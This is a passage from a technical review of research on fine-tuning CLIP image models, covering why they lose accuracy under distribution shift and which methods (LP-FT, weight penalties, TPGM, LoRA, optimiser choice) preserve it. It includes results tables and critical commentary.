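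The encoder W_e gives each of the 2,048 dictionary entries a strength, and TopK sets all but the 16 largest to zero. The decoder W_d adds up those 16 entries, each weighted by its strength, to produce r̃, an approximation of r. Training makes r̃ as close to r as possible. Since only 16 entries can be active for each image, many entries in the dictionary come to represent something recognisable. For one image of a ship, the active entries included one for schooners and another for pirate ships.

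Some evidence suggests that CLIP's predictions depend on such entries. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) passed the signal in a late layer of CLIP through a different sparse autoencoder, which lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy only from 68.3% to 64.8%. Switching off the entries most often active for each class greatly reduced accuracy, but switching off the same number of random entries had little effect.

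Morelli and colleagues kept their dictionary fixed and applied it to other versions of the model, using ImageNet test images. They report three measures:

- CKA compares two models' features for the same images. If X and Y hold the two sets of features with their averages subtracted, it equals ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating all the features together, or rescaling them, doesn't change it.
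- Unexplained variance is the dictionary's squared error divided by the variance of the features. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than giving every image the average feature vector.
- Feature overlap is the share of active dictionary entries that a model has in common with the zero-shot model.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CKA with zero-shot | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap | ImageNet (%) | Average of four shifts (%) |
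|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| Weight interpolation | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a feature penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8 | 64.5 |

(The shifts leave out ObjectNet. Morelli and colleagues took the accuracies for full fine-tuning and weight interpolation from other teams' runs, so these may not be the same models as the ones they measured.)

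Full fine-tuning changed the features drastically by all three measures. The dictionary did worse than the average feature vector, and only 19% of the active entries stayed the same. Morelli and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the model's semantic concepts.

The low overlap can't be read as a count of lost concepts, because when a dictionary reconstructs the features this badly, its entries may no longer stand for the same things. If fine-tuning had only rotated all the features, the dictionary would fail even though no information was lost. The CKA of 0.40 rules out a pure rotation, but stretching the features in some directions and shrinking them in others could also produce it, and a new head could undo that. The measurements also cover only ImageNet images, so they can't show whether the features of shifted images changed less.

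Accuracy can rise a lot without such large internal changes. Lim and colleagues studied MaPLe, a method that freezes CLIP's weights and trains a few extra input vectors. On the EuroSAT satellite images, it raised accuracy on the training classes from 42.6% to 73.1%. Among the most active dictionary entries for each class, an average of 6.9 stayed highly active, 0.5 dropped out and 4.1 were new. On most of their 11 datasets, almost no entries dropped out or came in, and the gains came from connecting existing concepts to classes differently. But MaPLe added only four points on the ImageNet classes it was trained on, and they did not test full fine-tuning.

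For the model in the last row of the table, Morelli and colleagues added the penalty λ‖r − r₀‖² to the training loss, where r and r₀ are the fine-tuned and zero-shot models' feature vectors for the same image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting model was more accurate on ImageNet than the fully fine-tuned one. Under shift, its average accuracy was 5.4 points higher than the fully fine-tuned model's and five points higher than the zero-shot model's.

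However, the measures of change do not track accuracy closely. Weight interpolation and the feature penalty gave nearly the same accuracy under shift, although the interpolated model's features had changed much more. Even in the penalised model, a third of the active dictionary entries differed. A model can evidently replace much of its dictionary without losing accuracy under shift.

This penalty applied only to the final features, and Mukhoti and colleagues had found that penalizing those alone was not enough to prevent concept forgetting. This is another hint that forgetting other tasks and losing robustness to distribution shift are separate problems.

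### Biased class scores

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, studied fine-tuning on data that lacks some of the classes the model was pretrained on. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on half of the classes in ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, then tested it on all the classes in the same style. Accuracy on the absent classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%, which looks like severe forgetting.

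To find out what had gone wrong, they split the model's probability for an absent class c into two factors:

p(c | x) = p(x is in some absent class) × p(c | x is in some absent class).

The second factor had not declined. When the model had to choose only among the absent classes, it did at least as well as before fine-tuning. The first factor had fallen sharply because no training image belonged to an absent class, so training kept lowering those classes' scores. It lowered them all in much the same way, which did not change their order.

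Suppose a model is given a sketch of a class that is absent from the training data. It gives a score of 9 to the right class, 7 to another absent class and 8 to a class in the training data. If fine-tuning lowers the scores of both absent classes by 4, to 5 and 3, the model wrongly picks the class that scored 8. Adding 4 to the score of every absent class restores the right answer.

Mai and colleagues made exactly this correction, with one constant for all absent classes. The results are averages over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

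| | Classes in the training data (%) | Absent classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3 | 3.5 |
| Constant estimated from score gaps on the training data | 80.3 | 30.5 |
| Constant chosen by treating some training classes as absent | 60.1 | 54.0 |
| Best constant, chosen on the test data | 73.6 | 47.6 |

Only the last constant needed data from the absent classes. With each of the three constants, accuracy on those classes was higher than before fine-tuning, so the features must have improved.

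A direct test of the features supported this finding. The team discarded the head and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector, computing the averages from separate images. Accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after it, but reached only 36.3% when the head was frozen during fine-tuning. The team suggests that with the head frozen, fine-tuning can lower the absent classes' scores only by changing the features, and that this does more harm than changing the head.

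This explains errors on missing classes much better than errors on shifted images. ImageNet's training data covers all 1,000 classes, so if CLIP misclassifies a sketch of a dog after being fine-tuned on ImageNet, the "dog" class was still in its fine-tuning data. Training raised the "dog" score on some images and lowered it on others. Because no classes were missing, there is no subset whose scores need raising, and adding the same constant to every class's score changes no predictions.

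Mai and colleagues' model could also adapt its features to the test style, because it trained on sketches of half the classes and was tested on sketches of the rest. CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, by contrast, trains on photographs and is then tested on sketches. Mai and colleagues call the loss from this kind of shift an "orthogonal dimension" of the problem. Their own result was reliable with plain stochastic gradient descent, but Adam-family optimisers, which Mao and Morelli's teams used for CLIP, gave worse results unless the learning rate was small.

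Biased scores could still contribute to the loss of accuracy under shift if a fine-tuned model overpredicts certain classes for drawings. One could test this by using half of ImageNet-Sketch to fit a separate constant to add to each class's score, then measuring accuracy on the other half. If this recovered most of the lost accuracy, the features and the rest of the head would account for little of the loss.

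A bias towards the training classes doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy on absent classes. In Lim and colleagues' tests, MaPLe lowered CLIP's accuracy on absent car models from 66.5% to 60.6%, even though the model could choose only among absent classes. Hardly any dictionary entries had changed there either, so the drop probably came from a change in how the model connects its concepts to classes.

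### Correlation and cause

Several internal changes accompany a loss of accuracy on other data. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the methods that moved the features furthest also showed the most forgetting. Onda and colleagues found that the further a model's weights moved after its peak, the more accuracy it lost on new classes, with correlations of 0.50 for descriptions and 0.73 for class names.

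In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) measured how widely CLIP spreads its attention over an image. Of the 80 runs, which trained on either satellite or pet images, half used full fine-tuning and half used LoRA, which trains small additions to frozen weights. Models whose attention stayed broader tended to keep more of their zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, with correlations of 0.61 for the satellite runs and 0.90 for the pet runs.

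Xia is right to treat attention as a diagnostic rather than a cause. Models trained on pets averaged 8.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with full fine-tuning and 58.0% with LoRA, so almost anything that differs between the two methods would correlate with accuracy across those runs. The learning rate also creates such correlations, because a higher rate makes everything in the model change more.

Interventions are better evidence. Adding a constant to the absent classes' scores reverses the collapse on those classes and changes nothing else in the model, so biased scores caused the collapse. For shifted images, Mao's and Morelli's teams used penalties to limit how far the features move during fine-tuning, which prevented much of the accuracy loss.

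Morelli and colleagues tried penalties that protected the overall position of the features, their individual coordinates, their main directions of variation, or the entries of the dictionary used in their own method, SAE-FT. Average accuracy on the four shifts was between 64.3% and 64.6% with every penalty, so the results do not show which part of the features' movement lowers robustness. If changes to particular concepts were responsible, protecting those concepts through the dictionary should have helped more than the other penalties did. Features that stay in place also keep matching the head they started with, so these penalties would work equally well whether fine-tuning destroys information or only leaves the features mismatched with the head.

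## Does more pretraining data protect a model?

CLIP gets its robustness from pretraining. On at least one task, models pretrained on more data, up to about a million images, keep more of their robustness after fine-tuning. Beyond that the evidence is mixed. In one large benchmark, the models with the most pretraining data ended up the least accurate under shift, though most of that loss disappears with a gentler training recipe.

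### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the text prompts used to build the zero-shot head, and the contrastive loss.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tests whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness. It uses 463,622 ImageNet training images for which the original Flickr text could be recovered. One network was trained on these images with the captions, as CLIP is, and another on the same images with class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two were about equally accurate under distribution shift, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's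 CLIP.

They then tried the reverse, keeping a broad collection of photographs but dropping nearly all the language. They pretrained a network on the 15 million images of YFCC, a Flickr collection, without the captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. A CLIP model trained with the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and its effective robustness was similar.

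Changing the prompts or the contrastive loss made little difference to robustness. The number of images also seemed an unlikely explanation, because Miller and colleagues had found that training on fewer images from the same dataset only moves a model along the baseline line. That left the source of the images, and Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP is robust mainly because its training images are more diverse. Their result does not show whether a model stays robust when someone fine-tunes it on a narrower dataset.

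### Fine-tuning on wildlife photographs

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining data and fine-tuned every model on iWildCam's 129,809 wildlife photographs. As Miller and colleagues had found, models pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate under distribution shift than models trained from scratch with the same in-distribution accuracy.

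Pretraining on 5,000 images gave no benefit, but 25,000 raised effective robustness noticeably, and more images raised it further. The subject of the photographs mattered little. Pretraining on ImageNet's objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, although the target task was to recognise animals. With 150,000 images, pictures generated by Stable Diffusion worked as well as real photographs, while fractal patterns helped much less.

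The finding that the number of images has no effect on effective robustness is about models tested on the task they were trained for, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. Here the pretraining images come from one dataset and the task from another, and a model may need a minimum number of images to learn features that carry over to the new task.

The benefit also stopped growing with more data. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million image-text pairs, and all of them fell on the same line as the models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Up to 300 times as much data neither raised nor lowered effective robustness on this task. On most pairs of DomainNet domains, as on FMoW, even ImageNet pretraining did not move the line.

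### ImageNet-RIB

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) did report harm. Its benchmark, ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark), uses eight variants of ImageNet. Five are the usual datasets for testing distribution shift. The other three were made by altering ImageNet validation photographs with software. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing turn the photographs into cartoons and drawings, and ImageNet-C corrupts them with effects such as noise and blur.

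The benchmark fine-tunes a model on one variant and tests it on the other seven. The robustness improvement for variant i is

RIᵢ = (1/7) Σ_{j≠i} (accuracy on j after fine-tuning on i − accuracy on j before).

The team repeated this for all eight variants and averaged the results to get the mean robustness improvement, or mRI. An mRI of −5 means that fine-tuning lowered accuracy under distribution shift by five points on average.

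The table shows results for ViT-B/16 with full fine-tuning. Each accuracy is an average over the eight variants, calculated from the published figures. Every model had already been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the two CLIP models in the last rows no longer used their zero-shot heads.

| Pretraining data | Before (%) | After (%) | mRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with augmentation | 42.7 | 44.0 | +1.3 |
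| ImageNet-21K | 50.1 | 50.0 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-21K, with augmentation | 57.8 | 52.3 | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6 | 22.6 | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B (2 billion pairs) | 61.5 | 23.4 | −38.1 |

(ImageNet-1K is the standard ImageNet. Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images.)

The two models that were most accurate under shift before fine-tuning were the least accurate after it. Their high initial accuracy explains little of this, because the augmented ImageNet-21K model started less than four points below the LAION-2B model and finished 29 points above it.

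The small positive score for ImageNet-1K is inflated by overlap between training and test images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, that model gained 26 points on ImageNet-Cartoon and 31 on ImageNet-Drawing, but both contain the photographs it had just trained on. On the five natural shifts, it lost three points on average. Without the ImageNet-C run, its mRI would be +0.6. The overlap would raise any model's score, though, so it can't explain a gap of 39 points between models.

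### Looking for the cause

The large losses might come from CLIP's contrastive training, regardless of how much data it was pretrained on. To check this, Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on smaller datasets, this time starting from the zero-shot head.

| Architecture | Pretraining pairs | Before (%) | After (%) | mRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 100 million | 38.6 | 31.3 | −7.3 |
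| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 42.6 | 18.8 | −23.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion | 48.7 | 15.7 | −33.0 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC, 15 million | 15.3 | 12.7 | −2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Conceptual 12M, 12 million | 21.4 | 14.3 | −7.1 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI, 400 million | 36.8 | 12.7 | −24.1 |

The ViT-B/32 rows are the best evidence that more pretraining data does harm in itself. The three models share an architecture and a type of data, and the loss grows with each increase in the amount of data. But the model pretrained on 100 million examples came from a separate study of captions that repeat text visible in the image, so its data may differ in more than quantity. The ResNet-50 rows are less convincing because a model that starts at 15% can't lose 24 points, and all three models finish within two points of each other.

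Architecture also matters a lot. A ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) pretrained on LAION-2B lost 16.9 points, while a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the same data lost 37.4.

To test whether the losses came from fine-tuning on unusual material such as sketches and cartoons, the team fine-tuned on ImageNet's own validation set, which contains 50,000 ordinary photographs. The LAION-2B model lost 16.2 points on ImageNet-V2 and 32.5 on ImageNet-R, while the ImageNet-1K model improved on every shift. The LAION-2B model had already been trained on 1.28 million photographs from the same source and still scored 75.6% on ImageNet-V2, so the training procedure is a more likely cause of the drop to 59.4% than the content of the 50,000 new photographs.

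Fine-tuning on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, caused an even larger drop in average accuracy on the eight ImageNet variants, from 48.7% to 4.8% for the ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION-2B and from 38.6% to 28.6% for the one pretrained on 100 million pairs. These drops reflect forgetting of a different task, however, rather than a loss of robustness on cars.

Using CKA, the team also found that fine-tuning changed the features of the OpenAI and LAION-2B models more than those of the others, with an especially large change at one layer in the sixth of the network's twelve blocks. Freezing that layer did not prevent the collapse, and the LAION-2B model's mRI fell further, from −38.1 to −50.1.

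Learning the new data too fast doesn't explain the loss of robustness either. The OpenAI and LAION-2B models fitted the fine-tuning images more slowly than the augmented ImageNet-21K model, yet their accuracy on shifted data dropped early in training.

### How the remedies scored

Hwang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with eight alternatives. Some names in the table need explaining:

- Learning without forgetting penalises a model for changing the outputs it gave before fine-tuning.
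- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights in proportion to their estimated importance for the earlier task.
- The model soup averages the weights of the pretrained model, the fully fine-tuned model and the models from the two penalty methods.
- Visual prompting freezes the network and learns a pattern to add to every image.

The scores are mRI for ViT-B/16, with augmentation for both ImageNet models.

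| Method | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.9 |
| Weight interpolation, equal shares | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 |
| Visual prompting | −4.5 | −8.0 | −8.2 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
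| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |

Averaging weights worked best for the ImageNet models. Methods that froze the encoder's weights worked best for the LAION-2B models, and LP-FT hardly helped them. That counts against a badly placed head as the cause, since these models already had a head trained on ImageNet's classes.

The score doesn't measure how well a model learns the target task, so an untouched model would get 0, which beats every method in the LAION-2B column. Linear probing reached only 77% on the ImageNet-A images it was trained on, while full fine-tuning reached 100%. The score for weight interpolation also depends on the mix. Giving the pretrained weights a nine-tenths share improved the LAION-2B score from −21.6 to −2.4, although the team found that ratio using the test results.

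When LoRA started from the zero-shot LAION-2B model, mRI was −52.5. That model's average accuracy had been 53.5%, so fine-tuning left it with almost no accuracy, which looks like outright training failure.

### A smaller update

All these runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001, a standard choice for ImageNet classifiers. Researchers who fine-tune CLIP usually use AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, with a learning rate around 0.00001. When Hwang and colleagues switched to those settings, most of the collapse disappeared.

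| Pretraining data | mRI, SGD | mRI, AdamW | Shifted accuracy after AdamW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with augmentation | +1.3 | +1.7 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, with augmentation | −5.5 | −2.2 | 55.6 |
| OpenAI | −38.0 | −5.7 | 54.9 |
| LAION-2B | −38.1 | −4.8 | 56.7 |

The gentler recipe did not sacrifice the target task, as the last three models all fitted 99.7% of their fine-tuning images. The team stresses that the ordering persists, and the two CLIP models still lose the most. But LAION-2B returns to first place in the last column, which adds each loss to the model's starting accuracy. Someone choosing a model by its final accuracy under shift would therefore pick a different one under each recipe.

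CLIP models that started from their zero-shot heads lost even less with AdamW: 0.9 points for OpenAI's, 2.2 for LAION-400M and 2.6 for LAION-2B. With SGD they had lost between 31 and 37 points. Two of the three roughly matched or beat the augmented ImageNet-21K model, so the supposed penalty for pretraining on more data mostly disappears.

A larger update can badly damage the other models too. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, the ImageNet-1K model lost 30.5 points. The two CLIP models from the table lost 56 to 59 points and also failed to fit their fine-tuning data properly.

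Lowering SGD's learning rate alone was not enough. The team lowered it to 0.00005 and trained for 25 epochs, but the LAION-2B model had still lost substantially more than 5.5 points by the time it had fitted its data. The choice of optimiser therefore matters as well as the learning rate.

*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) offers a plausible reason for this. In vision transformers, the layer that first converts image patches into vectors had far larger gradients than the other layers. SGD uses the same learning rate for every layer, so it either moves this layer too far or moves the rest too little. AdamW evens out the step sizes across layers.

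Averaged over five datasets, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 67.9% under shift when fine-tuned with SGD and 76.0% with AdamW. Freezing the first layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, raised the SGD score to 75.9%. In controlled experiments on ResNets, the large gradients came mainly from a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers. They appeared in networks pretrained with AdamW but not in those pretrained with SGD. ImageNet-RIB found no benefit from freezing a different layer, so its result does not test this explanation.

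The oversized update is probably only part of the explanation. The gap in those experiments was 8 points, not 33, and vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K had the same outsized gradients but lost little in ImageNet-RIB. Something else must make the large CLIP models more fragile, and it could still be the scale of their pretraining. But the 38-point figure mostly reflects an update that was too large for these models, so it is not a good estimate of the robustness lost by pretraining on two billion images.

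By contrast, an earlier paper, *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022), found that networks became more resistant to forgetting earlier tasks as their pretraining datasets grew. Larger models were also more resistant in that study, but *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that larger language models forget just as much as smaller ones for the same gain on a new task.

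### The size and breadth of the fine-tuning set

Hwang and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to small fine-tuning sets. When they fine-tuned the zero-shot LAION-2B model on a few ImageNet images per class, accuracy fell sharply on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. The drops were smaller when they used more images.

In the benchmark itself, smaller fine-tuning datasets also tended to cause larger losses. The LAION-2B model lost 53.7 points after fine-tuning on the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, but 12.9 after ImageNet-C, which contains 75 corrupted versions of each of 50,000 photographs. However, it lost more after fine-tuning on 50,000 sketches (46.9 points) than on the 10,000 photographs of ImageNet-V2 (39.4 points), so the variety of the images seems to matter as well as their number.

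Every run lasted ten epochs, so a run on all of ImageNet-C would make 500 times as many updates as one on ImageNet-A. If each update added to the damage, ImageNet-C should have been the worst set to train on. Perhaps the damage happens early, and a large dataset then has enough examples for the model to recover. That would fit the early drop in accuracy under distribution shift, but nobody has tested it directly. ImageNet-C also shares photographs with two of the test sets, which accounts for some of its advantage.

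Dataset size could partly explain why the studies disagree, but the studies with larger datasets also used the gentler optimiser. The iWildCam training set has 130,000 images and ImageNet has 1.28 million, while most sets in ImageNet-RIB have 50,000 or fewer. The CLIP runs on iWildCam used AdamW, as did Wortsman and colleagues on ImageNet. With AdamW at a low learning rate, ImageNet-RIB's small sets also did little harm, so a small dataset is dangerous mainly when combined with a large update.

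There is some evidence on the breadth of fine-tuning data at a fixed size. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which is mainly about adversarial attacks, includes a small test without them. It compares CLIP fine-tuned on 100,000 labelled ImageNet images with CLIP fine-tuned on 100,000 noisy image-text pairs from the web, both for ten epochs at the same learning rate. The ImageNet images slightly lowered accuracy on other datasets, and the web pairs slightly raised it. The web set was closer to CLIP's pretraining data in both its captions and its images, so the test can't separate their effects. Fang and colleagues' YFCC model also stayed robust when fine-tuned on class labels, and its labelled images came from the same broad collection as its pretraining images.

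### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

The models in ImageNet-RIB differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of scale. The ImageNet models learned from class labels and the CLIP models from captions. They also differed in how long they were pretrained and where their images came from.

A cleaner experiment would pretrain one architecture on random subsets of a single pool, such as 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion image-text pairs from LAION-2B. Each model should see the same total number of examples, because in language models longer pretraining can by itself make fine-tuning more harmful. The experiment would then use held-out images from the target dataset to tune the optimiser and learning rate separately for each model, and compare the models at equal in-distribution accuracy. The main version of ImageNet-RIB has no held-out images for this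 because it trains on every image in the fine-tuning set.

Experiments should also vary the size and breadth of the fine-tuning data independently, while holding the number of updates constant. If models with more pretraining data still lost more robustness, the amount of pretraining data would be the likely cause. The comparison should include final accuracy on shifted data, because a model that loses more robustness can still end up more accurate.

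## Can a different way of training prevent the loss?

For CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, several methods prevent the fall in average accuracy under distribution shift while keeping the gain on ImageNet. Some start from a better head, some limit how far the weights can move, and others keep part of CLIP's pretraining objective in the loss. They do less to preserve effective robustness, and they differ less from one another when combined with weight interpolation, which averages the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights.

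### Fitting the head first

An untrained head makes large errors at the start of fine-tuning, and every error changes the features as well as the head. LP-FT lets the head correct most of those errors before the features can move:

1. Freeze the image encoder and train only the head on the target dataset.
2. Unfreeze the encoder and train all the weights, starting from the new head.

Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT (linear probing, then full fine-tuning) moved the features less than ordinary full fine-tuning did, by a factor of about 20 on Living-17, 9 on FMoW's satellite images and 100 on Entity-30.

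Accuracy improved both in-distribution and under shift. The table gives their averages over six target datasets and ten shifted ones.

| Method | In-distribution (%) | Shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

LP-FT is more robust than full fine-tuning even when both reach the same accuracy on the target task. In a comparison of one network trained with each method, when both had reached 97.2% on CIFAR-10, the LP-FT network scored 90.2% on the shifted STL images and the fully fine-tuned one scored 81.8%.

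Changing the features only slightly is a drawback when they need to change more. On FMoW, where the pretrained features were probably poor, LP-FT reached 51.8% in-distribution accuracy, compared with 56.5% for full fine-tuning.

The averages imply that, over four ImageNet shifts, LP-FT scored about 60.5% and full fine-tuning from a random head scored 48.1%. But the team tried learning rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for the second stage of LP-FT and 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for full fine-tuning. They chose the lower range because it had given the best in-distribution accuracy on other datasets. A lower learning rate by itself protects CLIP's robustness, so some of the 12-point gap may come from the learning rate rather than the head.

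### When the model already has a good head

CLIP comes with a head made from class names, so it doesn't need one trained by linear probing. Nam, Heo and Lee (*Lipsum-FT*, 2024) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 from three different heads at the same learning rate. They trained on ImageNet and, separately, on the photographs in DomainNet, and tested the DomainNet models on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. All figures are percentages, and each shifted column is an average over four test sets.

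| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet shifts | DomainNet photographs | DomainNet shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 | 59.3 | 82.5 | 58.3 |
| Linear probing | 78.6 | 54.4 | 86.0 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuned from a head of zeros | 83.1 | 55.6 | 87.7 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuned from a probed head (LP-FT) | 82.1 | 53.3 | 86.7 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuned from the zero-shot head | 82.8 | 57.1 | 88.5 | 54.7 |

LP-FT had the lowest accuracy under shift, below even fine-tuning from a head of zeros, and the same was true with a smaller and a larger CLIP model. Its features had moved less than those of the model that started from zeros, so limiting how far the features move was not enough to preserve robustness. The probed head is the likely cause. The zero-shot head comes from text that describes a dog in general, while probing fits a new head to photographs of dogs. Probing alone lowered accuracy under shift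 by 5 points on ImageNet and 11 on DomainNet, and the fine-tuning stage of LP-FT recovered none of that loss.

These runs also give a better estimate of how much the starting head matters, because nothing else differed. On the ImageNet shifts, fine-tuning lost 3.7 points when it started from a head of zeros and 2.2 points when it started from the zero-shot head, so the zero-shot head prevented about two fifths of the loss.

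Kumar and colleagues got a much better result from LP-FT than Nam and colleagues did with the same CLIP model, at about 60.5% accuracy under shift compared with 53.3%. About half of the difference was already present after linear probing, when the models scored 58.1% and 54.4%. LP-FT depends heavily on how well this first stage goes. It is most useful for models that have no text encoder or for tasks on which the zero-shot head is poor.

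### Keeping the weights close

The simplest way to limit how much fine-tuning changes the pretrained model is to lower the learning rate or train for fewer steps. A lower learning rate preserves more accuracy under distribution shift but reduces the gain on the target data. Nam and colleagues found much the same trade-off when they trained for fewer steps.

Another option is to add a penalty to the training loss:

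cross-entropy + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, but this penalty, known as L2-SP, pulls each weight back towards its pretrained value, and pulls harder the further it has moved.

The penalty has helped only modestly. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under shift from 77.7% to 80.0%, while LP-FT reached 82.6% with a fifth as many settings to search. On ImageNet, Nam and colleagues found that it improved accuracy over four shifts by only 0.2 points for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 1.3 points for the larger ViT-L/14. A single λ sets the penalty's strength for every layer, so a penalty weak enough to let the last layers learn the task may be too weak to protect the first ones.

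### A separate limit for each layer

Setting the limits by hand for each layer is impractical. A vision transformer of the usual base size has 154 groups of weights, so even two choices per group would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, proposed learning the limits from data. Their method, TPGM, gives each group a radius γ and moves any weights that have gone too far back to that distance:

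θ̃ = θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) / max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖/γ).

If a layer has moved a distance of 2 and its radius is 0.5, the formula keeps a quarter of the movement. If the layer has moved less than 0.5, the formula leaves it alone. Training alternates between three steps:

1. Update the weights on training images in the usual way.
2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the radii to lower the loss on separate validation images. The radii start close to zero.
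3. Apply the formula to every layer.

The learned radii were smaller for layers near the input than for layers near the output. This fits the common view that early layers detect general patterns such as edges, while later layers are more specific to the task.

Tian and colleagues also analysed a linear model. Suppose that the projection keeps a share α of the movement. They proved that the expected error is at most

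(1 − α)ετ + (ε + α‖θ − θ₀‖)τ⊥,

where ε is the distance from the pretrained weights to the ideal ones, and τ and τ⊥ measure how much of a typical input lies inside and outside the directions that the training data covers. Keeping more of the movement lowers the first term but raises the second, so movement is worth more when the pretrained model is far from ideal. However, the expression is a straight line in α, and its lowest point is always at one end, with either no movement or all of it. The theorem therefore does not explain why a limit somewhere in between should work best.

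Tian and colleagues report that TPGM gave relative improvements over full fine-tuning of 10% on ImageNet-Sketch and 22% on DomainNet's sketches. When Nam and colleagues applied it to CLIP ViT-B/16, average accuracy on four ImageNet shifts rose from 57.1% to 61.8%. They applied it only once, after fine-tuning, which amounts to weight interpolation with a separate mixing coefficient for each layer.

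TPGM helps under shift, which is a little surprising because the validation images come from the target dataset and contain no information about sketches or paintings. This may be because the radii start near zero and grow only as far as needed to reduce the validation loss. Layers that contribute little to the task would then stay close to their pretrained weights.

A later method from the same research group, selective projection decay, applies a strong penalty to some layers and leaves the others free to change. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) classes it with TPGM and weight interpolation among the methods that explicitly keep the weights close to the pretrained ones. In its measurements of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, the weights moved a distance equal to 0.38 of their original size with full fine-tuning, 0.11 with TPGM and 0.08 with weight interpolation.

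Across the methods compared, models that had moved further from the pretrained model did worse at zero-shot classification, with a correlation of −0.82 between distance and accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks that distance lowers accuracy, because the three models that moved furthest had been trained to resist adversarial attacks. Such training also changes the images the model learns from, which could itself lower accuracy.

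### Low-rank updates

LoRA restricts the form of the change. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is 768 × 768, B could be 768 × 8 and A could be 8 × 768. Training then adjusts 12,288 numbers for that matrix instead of 589,824.

LoRA limits the rank of the change to W₀ but not its size. Making A and B ten times larger makes the change a hundred times larger without raising its rank. So although Chopra and colleagues argue that LoRA keeps the model near its pretrained weights by confining it to a small subspace, LoRA still needs a suitable learning rate to do so.

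LoRA's results on ImageNet-RIB fit that caution, ranging from among the safest to a complete collapse. Chopra and colleagues combined LoRA with two penalties and kept CLIP's average accuracy under distribution shift at 57.0%, compared with 57.4% for the zero-shot model, while raising its accuracy on ImageNet. That result does not isolate LoRA's contribution.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

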